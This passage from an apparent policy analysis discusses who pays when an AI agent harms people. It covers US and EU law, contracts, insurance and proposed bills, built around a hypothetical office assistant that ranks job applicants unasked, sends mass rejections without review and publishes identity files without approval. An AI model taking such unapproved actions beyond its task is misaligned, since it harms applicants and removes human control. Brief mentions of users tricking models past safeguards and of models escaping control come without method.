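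The gap is therefore smaller than the phrase "unpredictable AI" suggests. It covers behaviour that careful testing would have missed, but not behaviour that surprised the company only because it never tested the agent.

If a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, the developer may argue that the user's act broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that the developer would have to prove who the user was and what the user did, and possibly that its own safeguards were adequate.

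### Causes spread over several companies

Workday's latest filings show how hard it can be to prove causation, even for a product built for hiring. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, more than 11,500 organisations use the software, and each decides whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them. Two companies built those features. The data the claimants obtained did not include ages, and their expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Applicants described rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

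These are one side's arguments, and the judge has not ruled on them. Defendants would have even more to argue about with a general-purpose agent, because the model developer, the agent builder and the staffing firm could each blame the other two for harm A.

An expert could investigate by rerunning the assistant on the same 400 applications, first without the firm's old files, then with neutral instructions, then with a different model. That would require good logs and the model version used that evening, which the developer may have withdrawn before the trial. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that missing evidence is not neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. A court that accepted this could count a missing log against the company that should have kept it, which would also give companies a reason to keep logs.

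A jury may also blame the software. Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that a model can absorb blame that belongs to the people and institutions behind it. To test what happens to such blame, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault in written cases such as a fake-kidnapping scam and an accidental loss of data. About 36% gave some of the fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that the system could not bear legal fault and asked the participants to divide the fault again.

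Much of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the person using the system rather than to the company that supplied it. This happened in 27% to 73% of the relevant answers, depending on how the researchers counted. In US states where any fault by the victim bars compensation, even a small shift of blame to the victim could leave them with nothing. The applicants in the recruitment case did nothing careless, so a jury would be more likely to shift the blame to the staffing firm. The size of the effect at trial is uncertain because this was an online experiment, and real jurors hear lawyers argue and can discuss the case with one another.

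### Losses that no law covers

Some people can prove exactly what happened and still have no legal claim. Suppose the assistant had marked applicants down for using an unfashionable typeface, and had done so equally often for men and women. A rejected applicant would have no claim under US discrimination law, because typeface is not a protected characteristic. A negligence claim would probably fail too, because courts are generally reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses between strangers. The EU's product directive does not cover lost job opportunities.

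This gap also exists with human recruiters, who can reject people for silly reasons without owing them anything, and most people would not want a lawsuit over every bad hiring decision. But thousands of employers could use an AI assistant that rejects people for the same silly reason. A candidate might then be rejected for every job they apply for, with no more right to compensation than someone rejected once.

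### A defendant with no money

The claimant may win against a company that cannot pay. Suppose the loss is 100,000 euros and the court puts 70% of the fault on the staffing firm, 20% on the agent builder and 10% on the model developer. The staffing firm has only 10,000 euros.

If each company owes only its own share, the claimant receives 10,000 from the firm, 20,000 from the builder and 10,000 from the developer, or 40,000 euros in all. Under full joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the unpaid 60,000 from the builder or the developer.

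Some US states use a compromise in which only a defendant with more than half of the fault can be held liable for the whole loss. Here that defendant is the staffing firm, so the claimant still receives 40,000 euros. The compromise prevents a large company from having to pay for everything because of a small mistake, but it leaves the claimant undercompensated when the defendant most at fault is also the poorest.

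The EU directive uses joint and several liability for defective products. It allows countries to use compensation schemes for people whose claims fail because the liable companies are insolvent, but does not require them to create any.

### How contracts move the bill

Nguyen and colleagues leave aside how a developer and the company deploying its model should split the fault, because two corporations can settle this by contract. That may be realistic for two large companies, but a small agent builder usually has to accept the developer's standard terms.

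The business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 generally capped the developer's liability to a customer at what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Both companies promised, with conditions, to defend customers against claims that the service infringed someone's intellectual property, but neither made a similar general promise about discrimination or leaked files. Customers had to cover the developer against certain claims from outsiders, including claims arising from uses that broke the terms. OpenAI's customers also had to cover it against claims related to their own applications, which would include an office assistant.

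If the agent builder pays the model developer 50,000 euros a year and loses 2 million euros because of a fault in the model, a cap of one year's fees limits its recovery to 50,000 euros, or 2.5% of the loss. The builder will probably have a similar cap in its own terms, so a staffing firm that pays 3,000 euros a year for the assistant could recover no more than 3,000 euros from the builder.

Usage policies can shift more of the burden to deployers. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, without human review. A deployer whose assistant sends 340 rejections overnight without that review breaks the rule. The ban may encourage deployers to add a review step, but it also helps the developer argue that the deployer must pay any resulting claims. Anthropic's 2025 policy also requires human review for employment decisions,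 but only where the model's output goes directly to consumers. It is unclear whether a job applicant who receives an automatic rejection counts as a "consumer".

None of these terms binds the applicants, who never agreed to them. The terms determine who bears the loss after a claimant has gone to court, or whether a company can recover what it paid. Under the EU directive, a model developer that has compensated an injured person can seek reimbursement from other liable companies, subject to national law, and may also try to use the builder's indemnity. So a rule that lets victims sue the richest company doesn't guarantee that this company will bear the loss in the end.

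Legislators have limited a few of these arrangements. Colorado voids some indemnities between developers and deployers in discrimination cases. The EU directive specifically allows larger customers of small software companies to agree not to seek reimbursement from those companies for a defective component.

The deployer's customers may also end up with the loss. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the client.

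### Insurance

If the staffing firm is insured, its lack of money may not matter. But some insurers are reducing cover for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI.

The staffing firm would probably claim under other policies, using employment practices insurance for harm A and cyber insurance for harm B. Payment would depend on each policy's exclusions. An employer that bought its policies before it used agents could easily discover a gap in coverage only after making a claim.

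Insurers have good reason to be cautious because many products depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing 100,000 euros. The expected total loss is 1 million euros a year. If the losses are independent, the actual total will usually be within a few hundred thousand euros of that figure, and the insurer can set a sensible premium. If one faulty model update would hit all 1,000 companies at once, the expected total is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing 100 million euros.

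Specialist cover has also appeared. In 2025 Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering insurance against claims caused by AI tools that perform badly. Armilla assesses a tool beforehand, and the policy can pay if the tool's performance falls below the expected level. This suits a customer-service chatbot whose accuracy drops, but it fits harm A less well, since the office assistant may have done all its advertised tasks as accurately as ever on the evening it ranked the applicants.

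### Who pays for harms A and B

For harm A, the staffing firm is the most likely defendant in both the US and the EU. In the US, applicants could bring a disparate-impact claim under federal law and perhaps sue the agent builder as the firm's legal agent. A claim against the model developer would be much weaker, because nobody delegated hiring to it.

The compensation could be small. There were only six jobs, so an average applicant's chance of getting one was 1.5%. If a job was worth $30,000, that chance was worth $450. Federal law does not provide damages for distress in disparate-impact cases, and few lawyers would take a $450 claim. Applicants would have to sue as a group, which Workday is now trying to prevent in Mobley's case.

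Applicants in the EU have two advantages. Once they present facts that suggest sex discrimination, equality law requires the defendant to disprove it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts decisions of this importance made without any human involvement, and entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a breach. Claims under both laws would mainly be against the staffing firm. The product directive would help only if the rejection caused a medically recognised injury.

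Harm B also falls outside the product directive in most cases, because publishing files does not destroy or corrupt them. The GDPR is more useful because it allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss, although applicants must prove they suffered some damage. The staffing firm is the obvious defendant because it decided to use the data. If the agent builder handled the files on the firm's behalf, it had its own duty to keep them secure, and it may well have breached that duty by supplying an assistant that can publish identity papers without approval. If both companies are responsible, each is liable to applicants for the full amount.

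In the US, job applicants could sue for negligence if criminals have used their identity papers. Those who only fear misuse would have more difficulty, because federal courts require a concrete injury. Colorado's general privacy act would not help them, since its definition of a consumer excludes job applicants.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Harm A, the skewed rejections | Staffing firm; possibly the agent builder as its agent in law | Staffing firm |
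| Harm B, the public folder | Staffing firm or agent builder if careless, mainly for losses that have already happened | Staffing firm; also the agent builder if it failed in its own security duty |

Premise 4 therefore holds best for harm B in the EU, where applicants have a realistic claim against the company that chose the default setting. It is weakest for harm A, because the staffing firm will probably bear most of that loss however much the builder or the model contributed. If the firm has neither money nor insurance, the applicants may bear the loss themselves.

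### Can ordinary tort law adapt?

Some lawyers think legislators should leave these problems largely to the courts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that tort law, the general law of compensation for wrongs, needs "adaptation, not fresh lawmaking". Negligence and product liability already provide the basic tools. Manufacturers are liable for defects and users for careless use, and courts decide what was reasonable in the circumstances.

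The best argument for this view is that a general standard needs no list of covered uses. Legislators in Colorado and the EU had to decide in advance which decisions or purposes matter, and the office assistant can fall outside both laws. A court can look at what happened and ask whether a sensible builder would have added a confirmation step. In Mobley's case, the court applied laws written long before modern AI to a program that rejects job applicants, and held that it did not need new legislation to do so.

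But this argument works better for some gaps than others. Courts can develop rules about missing logs, or decide that a supplier of general software is sometimes an agent in law. They are less likely to create a right to compensation for every lost opportunity, and they can't make an insolvent company pay money it doesn't have. *Law Proofing the Future* itself recognises that it may be hard to tell whether a coding choice, poor training data or an unforeseeable interaction between systems caused a harm.

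The law also takes time to adapt. Mobley sued in 2023, and more than three years later the parties are still arguing over who may join his case. Garcia's case settled before a jury could decide who was at fault. An agent builder choosing default settings today can learn from these cases that it might be sued, but not yet how careful it has to be.

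## Proposals for a different division

Legislators can set the standard of care for agent builders without waiting for the courts. By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three wide-ranging bills on the most advanced AI, as well as drafts that deal mainly with liability. None of the bills had passed. Campaign groups and researchers had also written proposals.

The bills differ on whether they would override state laws such as Colorado's. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws.

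Most of the proposals fall into five groups, though a single bill may draw on several. The case for the present division assumes that the relevant uses are known, that each company knows its duties and can control its share of the risk, and that injured people can enforce their claims. Each group of proposals tries to make some of these assumptions true and to avoid relying on others.

### Strict liability for the model developer

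Under the simplest proposal, a model developer would pay for the harm its model causes, however careful it had been. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for US states written by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It declares training and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. Courts have long treated blasting with explosives this way, so whoever sets off the charge pays for the damage even if they were careful. A developer could not escape liability by showing that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

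The bill covers only catastrophes: at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. California, New York and Illinois count the victims of a single incident, but the institute would add up the deaths and injuries that one developer's models cause over twelve months. Under that rule, 100 fatal mistakes in 100 different hospitals would meet the threshold.

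The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, could reach much smaller harms. Hashim and colleagues say it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That is close to strict liability, though whether it qualifies depends on the final wording. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

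Strict liability doesn't depend on the first two premises. The developer pays for whatever goes wrong, so it has a reason to work out an agent's uses and the necessary tests itself, without anyone having to specify them. Injured people no longer have to prove carelessness, which also fixes part of the problem with premise 4. But strict liability depends heavily on premise 3, because making a company pay for a risk it can't reduce doesn't improve safety.

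In the recruitment case, the institute's bill would change nothing, since neither harm is close to a catastrophe. The SAFE AI Act might cover harm B, the public folder, because nobody intended the assistant to publish identity papers. The model developer would then pay for a default that the agent builder had chosen. Harm A, the skewed rejections, is harder to classify. The manager wanted the vacancies filled, which always means rejecting some applicants, so a court would have to decide whether "unintended" applies to the rejections, the ranking or the effect on women. Even if the applicants won that argument, they would have to show a loss that the law compensates.

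Holding the developer liable for the builder's default setting may seem unfair, but a defender of the rule would reply that it would lead builders to change the setting, because the developer would soon refuse to serve builders whose products publish files without asking, or charge them more. This works only if the developer can inspect the builder's product. The institute's bill weakens this pressure. It voids any contract that requires a customer to cover the developer's liability under the act, and it provides for contribution from other frontier developers but not from agent builders or deployers.

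Deployers may also take less care. In the worked example, a developer that paid for every loss would install its safeguard, but no deployer would have a reason to review the agent's work. The institute's bill leaves ordinary negligence law in place, so a victim could still sue a careless deployer, but would have little reason to do so if a rich developer had to cover the full loss without proof of fault.

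Industry's strongest objection to strict liability is that it would hold back useful products. In a commentary on a 2024 bill, the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, calls this the best argument against strict liability, but replies that the rule only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. The reply is sound if the developer collects enough of the benefit. Suppose a model brings the public 100 million euros of benefit and causes 10 million euros of harm, but earns its developer only 8 million. Under strict liability the developer would withdraw the model, although the public is far better off with it. A company that sells access can usually avoid this by raising its price, since its customers gain so much, but a company that gives its model away doesn't have that option.

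The institute would therefore be strictest with developers of downloadable models, holding them liable for five years after release for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy of the model or any model derived from it. Since a developer can't recall copies, the rule would mainly affect its decision to publish. That is defensible if the model could help somebody make a weapon, but the rule might mainly deprive researchers and small companies of models that pose little danger.

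Nuclear power, the industry that people cite most often as a model for AI, is an awkward precedent for strict liability because it puts the burden on the party that corresponds to the deployer, and limits it. Many countries make a nuclear plant's operator liable without fault and exempt the company that designed the reactor. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to carry insurance that also covers their suppliers, and it caps the total liability for an accident, now at about $16 billion.

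The comparison with a nuclear plant operator works better for a developer that runs the model on its own computers, because it can monitor the system and shut it down. A staffing firm that subscribes to the model lacks that control, and has no licence and few assets. But once somebody downloads the model and runs it elsewhere, the developer loses that control too and looks much more like the reactor's designer.

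### One company pays the victim first

Another approach is joint and several liability, which holds several companies liable and prevents any of them from avoiding liability by blaming another. The EU already applies it to defective products. A second model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would introduce it in US states for frontier models, and the Institute for Law & AI recommends that Congress adopt it for harms involving AI systems.

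The institute's bill treats a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. The developer can avoid being treated as the manufacturer only by proving that somebody else altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning, instructions and connections to company records would not count as such alterations. If the model is defective, liability extends to every developer, distributor and deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. The bill defines "deployer" to include anyone who integrates a model, so both the agent builder and the staffing firm would be deployers.

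The bill would require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. It would void a customer's promise to cover a frontier developer's liability. Courts would also have to consider whether people could realistically have used the controls they had, so an approval button would not clear a developer if the agent asked for approval so often that nobody read the requests.

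This repairs premise 4. Applicants would no longer suffer because one company was bankrupt or three companies blamed each other. Tracing the cause would shift to the companies, which have the logs and can afford experts.

For harm B, however, the bill is limited because liability depends on a defect in the *model*. If the model was sound and only the builder's default was at fault, the applicants would have to rely on other law. The EU directive avoids this problem by treating the finished software as a product too, although it rarely covers a loss of privacy. Harm A would fall largely outside the bill, as it does outside the directive. A legislature that wanted joint and several liability for harm A would have to add it to discrimination law, where Colorado now divides fault between developer and deployer.

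Large suppliers object that a company with 10% of the fault could have to pay 100% of the loss, because claimants will pursue whoever has the most money. But if the staffing firm cannot pay, the loss must fall on either a partly responsible company or an applicant who did nothing wrong. The company can at least protect itself, for instance by requiring its customers to carry insurance. The bill's wording leaves some doubt about how far it goes. It makes each company jointly liable "to the extent" that its conduct caused the harm, and a defence lawyer would argue that this means only the company's own share.

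The AI LEAD Act, a compromise proposed in Congress, would let people sue developers over defective AI systems and would hold the developer responsible before the deployer. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent, though the deployer could still be liable for misuse or unauthorised modifications. In the text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the term "deployer" covers both those who use a system for themselves and those who operate it for somebody else. Holding the developer responsible first would help a small employer that bought a faulty hiring tool, but it could let a careless deployer off too lightly unless courts interpret misuse broadly.

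Joint and several liability does more to compensate victims than to prevent harm. The amount each company finally pays depends on how the court divides the cost. In the worked example, an equal division gave no deployer a reason to review the agent's work. The institute's bill would divide the cost according to factors such as each company's causal contribution and access to information. Those factors do not clearly reward a company for being careful, so another rule has to do that.

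Car insurance shows how victims can be compensated before fault is settled. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer of a self-driving car to pay people injured while the car was driving itself. The insurer can then claim against the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. An injured pedestrian does not have to find out whether a sensor, an update or the owner caused the crash. But the rule relies on every car already having an insurer and on injuries being easy to recognise, whereas office software has no compulsory insurer and the people it harms may not know they have been harmed.

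### Duties that follow control

The proposals above concern who pays after harm occurs. A third approach changes who must take precautions beforehand, assigning each duty to the company that controls the relevant part of the agent, regardless of that company's legal title or marketing claims.

Singhal favours rules that follow an action along the chain from provider to deployer to overseer, and would hold people accountable according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. One reason is that a model merges many people's judgments into one component, so a flaw in that component affects every product built on it at once, unless something further down the chain catches it. Engineers call this common-mode failure and address it by adding a different kind of safeguard.

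A statute of this sort might require whoever sets an agent's default permissions to make it ask before it publishes, deletes or pays for anything. Whoever trains the model would have to test how it behaves with common tools and give builders the results. Whoever sets the task would have to name a person to receive the agent's questions. Each company would also have to report serious harm to the others in the chain. The Institute for Law & AI recommends several duties that would fit, including testing for unexpected abilities, such as acting as an agent, and monitoring, reporting and responding to harm after release. It would also adjust obligations according to whether a harm can be contained and put right.

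Legislators could instead write one general duty of care and let the courts fill in the details. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft, would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. A general duty adapts to new products, but it gives little guidance to a company choosing an agent's default settings.

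These specific duties rely far less on premise 1 because they attach to actions, such as sending, deleting, publishing and paying, which are fewer and easier to list than purposes. The compulsory documents and reports fix the problem with premise 2. Short amendments could move existing laws partway in this direction. Colorado could require developers to provide documents even when they did not market their product for the decision in question. The EU could remove the clause that lets a provider avoid cooperating with its customer by forbidding high-risk uses.

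In the recruitment case, the agent builder would have had to make the assistant ask before it opened the folder to the public. That would very probably have prevented harm B. A limit on bulk email would have held back most of the 340 rejections until the morning. Harm A might still have happened, since a busy manager could have approved the whole batch with one click. Somebody would have to compare the scores of men and women, and it makes sense to require that when the assistant first asks permission to reject people in bulk. The staffing firm would also have had to report both harms to the builder, who could then have changed the default for all its other customers.

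A lawyer would object that control is a vague test because, while marketing is documented, control of an agent may shift whenever the customer connects a new tool or changes a setting. With products such as HubSpot's Breeze, the vendor and the customer both do some of the building. The best answer is to hold the company that ships a default setting responsible for it until the customer knowingly changes it, and to have the software record the change. This rule would settle most cases, but it helps less with an agent that operates a whole browser, because the builder has no list of tools to restrict.

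Small builders would bear part of the cost, though a confirmation step costs little compared with a full conformity assessment. The larger risk is requiring a long form for every incident. Agents make many trivial mistakes, and a builder that receives 10,000 reports of misspelled names may overlook the one report about identity papers.

Companies may also fear that their reports will be used against them in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses case studies from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency lowers the liability of responsible developers. But regulators in those industries already demand extensive records, so the comparison is little help in judging what one AI company would gain by documenting its faults when its competitors don't. It better supports requiring all AI companies to document their faults.

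Aviation also protects people who report safety problems. US airlines must report serious accidents, and federal law keeps the accident board's report out of lawsuits for damages. Pilots can report lesser mistakes confidentially to a NASA scheme, and the regulator generally waives the penalty if the mistake was not deliberate. An AI law could likewise require reports of serious harm and protect voluntary reports of near misses. Victims would still need access to the underlying logs, as they have to the facts of a plane crash, or the protection would deprive them of evidence.

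### Public oversight while agents run

Most AI laws provide for checks on a product or a company's documents at particular times. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these intermittent checks do not equip regulators to supervise agents or intervene in their actions. They also doubt that rules built around a single model or system can address risks that arise only when an agent interacts with the real world. The alternative is for a public authority to monitor agents continuously.

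The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies that train frontier models, to test each model before anyone used it, including the company's own staff. The models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs quotes one of the sponsors as saying that no industry gets to police itself.

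Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. In a September letter, a coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits. The coalition argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies disclose only what they choose to.

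Oversight could also extend to agents already in use. Builders might have to keep action logs that an authority could inspect, and each agent might carry an identifier showing which company built it and who is using it. This would repair premise 2, because the authority could learn about new uses as they appeared and tell everybody else. It would also make premise 4 less important, since an authority can act before anyone sues.

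Evaluators inside the model developer would probably not have prevented either harm in the recruitment case. They would be looking for help with weapons or signs of a model escaping control, and they would never see the staffing firm's drive. Logs at the agent builder would be more useful, and the authority could use them without reading anyone's email. If builders had to publish how many folders their assistants had made public without approval, that figure alone would have been cause for concern, provided that earlier customers had had the same accident. An identifier on each rejection letter would not have stopped harm A, but it would have told applicants that an agent wrote the letter and which company had built the agent, giving them a starting point for inquiries.

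One objection is that the state would see too much private information, since agents' logs contain medical notes, trade secrets and the contents of people's mailboxes. Another is that nobody could read all the logs. If one builder had 5,000 customers who each gave their assistants 20 tasks a day, the builder would collect 100,000 logs daily. At five minutes each, reading them would take more than 1,000 full-time inspectors.

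Sampling addresses both objections fairly well. Companies could keep the logs themselves, send the authority summary counts, and open individual records only when the counts looked wrong or somebody complained. But this still requires staff who understand agents, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that governments struggle to provide the necessary expertise and money. Timing is a further problem for the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months, by which time the models would have changed considerably.

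Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for placing resident inspectors at model developers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating power plant, where they can walk around and talk to staff instead of relying on paperwork. This is practical because the country has only a few dozen sites. Few companies train frontier models, so a similar scheme could cover them all. It could not extend to all deployers, because no government could place an inspector in every staffing firm that subscribes to an office assistant.

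### Independent verification and insurance

If public inspectors are scarce, private ones might do some of the work. In some proposals, an outside organisation tests a product or a company, and the result affects what the company owes if something goes wrong. In others, the law requires companies to carry insurance, and insurers check the companies because they will have to pay claims.

The most generous proposals offer companies immunity from liability. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes ordinary liability as the stick and immunity as the carrot for companies that submit to measures such as audits and disclosure. Immunity should in principle encourage companies to disclose their faults. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, proposed a similar exchange. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI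 developers to list training data* (2025) describes it as a conditional liability shield for developers that publish details of how they trained their models.

California came close to adopting a similar proposal in Senate Bill 813. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarises an early version, under which certification might have protected developers in civil actions involving their models. By January 2026 the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), which names the organisation Fathom as the bill's source. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither the commission nor the protection for developers.

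The statute California enacted, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, is modest. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These organizations must have technical expertise, manage their conflicts of interest, and report each year on their standards and methods. The company under assessment may pay them a market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The law does not require any developer or deployer to hire these organizations. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reports.

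The act makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. An agent builder could therefore present its audit as evidence that it had been careful, but the court could disagree. Oddly, the provision refers to the fact that an audit took place, not to its findings. A court would presumably want to read the findings too, since an audit that uncovered a dangerous default would hardly help a builder that left it in place. Breaching a standard does not by itself create liability.

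Federal bills also rely on verification. The FRONTIER Act began in July 2026 as a plan for audits and transparency reports. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces that plan to a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would use independent organisations, whereas the SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, could be paid by AI companies, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*). Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety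 backlash*).

Verification mainly fixes the problem with premise 2, since even a small staffing firm can understand "does not publish files without asking". Insurance fixes the part of premise 4 that concerns companies without money, and it can also restore a small firm's reason to take care. In the worked example, with the developer's safeguard in place, an insurer that could see a deployer's review might take up to 750 euros off the premium, which is more than the 600 euros the review costs. Even a firm with no assets would want that discount.

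Senate Bill 813 would have been of limited use in the recruitment case because the builder released its assistant in January 2028, just as the criteria for designating verifiers were due. If a qualified organisation had tested the assistant anyway, it would very likely have noticed the folder setting, because permissions are an obvious thing to check. It would have found the unrequested ranking only if it had thought to give the assistant vacancies to fill. Compulsory insurance would have helped applicants whom the staffing firm owed money. A full liability shield would have harmed applicants, since the builder could have defeated their claim by passing a test of correspondence and scheduling.

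Critics doubt both the verifiers' independence and their methods. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that a blueprint for federal rules depends on third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations whose methods do not yet exist. Independence is difficult even for well-regarded evaluators. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, gives the example of METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and relied on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the incident.

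Some of these problems can be worked around. Nobody knows how to certify that an agent is safe in general, but a tester can check whether it asks before publishing a folder, and can run it ten times on a set of invented applications. Verifiers could start with tests like these and leave the rest to research. To prevent companies from choosing lenient verifiers, a public body could collect the fees and assign the verifiers, though California's law does not provide for this.

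Aviation shows the risk of letting verifiers get too close to the company they check. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional inquiry found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the aircraft's flight-control software. Nuclear power is a more encouraging example. If one US reactor has a very costly accident, the operators of all the others must contribute to the compensation. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US operators also founded a body to inspect one another's plants. AI developers that shared losses would have a reason to care about their competitors' safety. Sharing would also spread the cost if one faulty model harmed thousands of customers at once.

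### Choosing and combining

The table compares the five families. It assumes that legislators would adopt each one alone.

| Proposal | Incentive to take care | Compensation | Cost to small firms | Downloadable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for model developers | Strong for developers, weaker for deployers | Good for recognised losses if the developer can pay | Mostly higher prices | Developers answer for copies they can't recall, so fewer may publish |
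| Joint and several liability | Depends on how the companies divide the cost | Good as long as one responsible company can pay | Potentially ruinous for a small builder that must pay for others | Helps if the victim can identify the developer or whoever runs the copy |
| Duties that follow control | Strong for the precautions on the list | None by itself | Moderate, mainly for agent builders | Many duties pass to whoever runs the copy |
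| Public oversight | Strong where inspectors look | None by itself | Low if it covers only large developers | Little reach once people have their own copies |
| Verification or compulsory insurance | Depends on honest tests and on what insurers can see | None from verification; insurance pays up to its limit | Fees and premiums | A test covers the published version, not later changes |

Assigning duties according to control works particularly well with joint and several liability, because the duties prevent harm and the liability rule compensates people when prevention fails. A legislature could link the two by telling courts to put most of the final cost on whichever company broke its duty. If the builder had left out the confirmation step, the applicants could collect from any responsible company, but the builder would bear most of the cost in the end. This restores the incentive to take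 care that a fixed division removes.

Compulsory insurance would support either liability rule, though insurers would need time to learn how to price it. Legislators could at first require it only for agents that can send money, publish files or contact large numbers of people, so that small businesses using more limited agents would not have to pay for it.

Strict liability can be added to these rules if it covers only catastrophes, where the developer has the most influence and no small company could pay the damages. The Future of Life Institute's two bills work this way, as each leaves other claims intact. Strict liability would be much harder to combine with immunity for companies that pass an audit, because it makes a developer pay even if it was careful, while the immunity excuses the developer for having been careful. The milder Californian rule, which treats an audit only as evidence,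 avoids this conflict in negligence cases, though the audit would be largely irrelevant in a strict liability case.

Government evaluators could work at the handful of companies that train frontier models, while private verifiers test the products of the far more numerous agent builders and report serious faults to the evaluators' agency. Neither group would check a criminal running a downloaded model at home. The decision to publish the model affects that risk more than anything a regulator, auditor or insurer does later.

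Harm A remains difficult under all of these rules, because each applicant's claim is too small to be worth bringing, even against a richer or better-insured defendant. An authority that could demand the scores, compare men's with women's, and fine the company responsible would help those applicants more than another right to sue.
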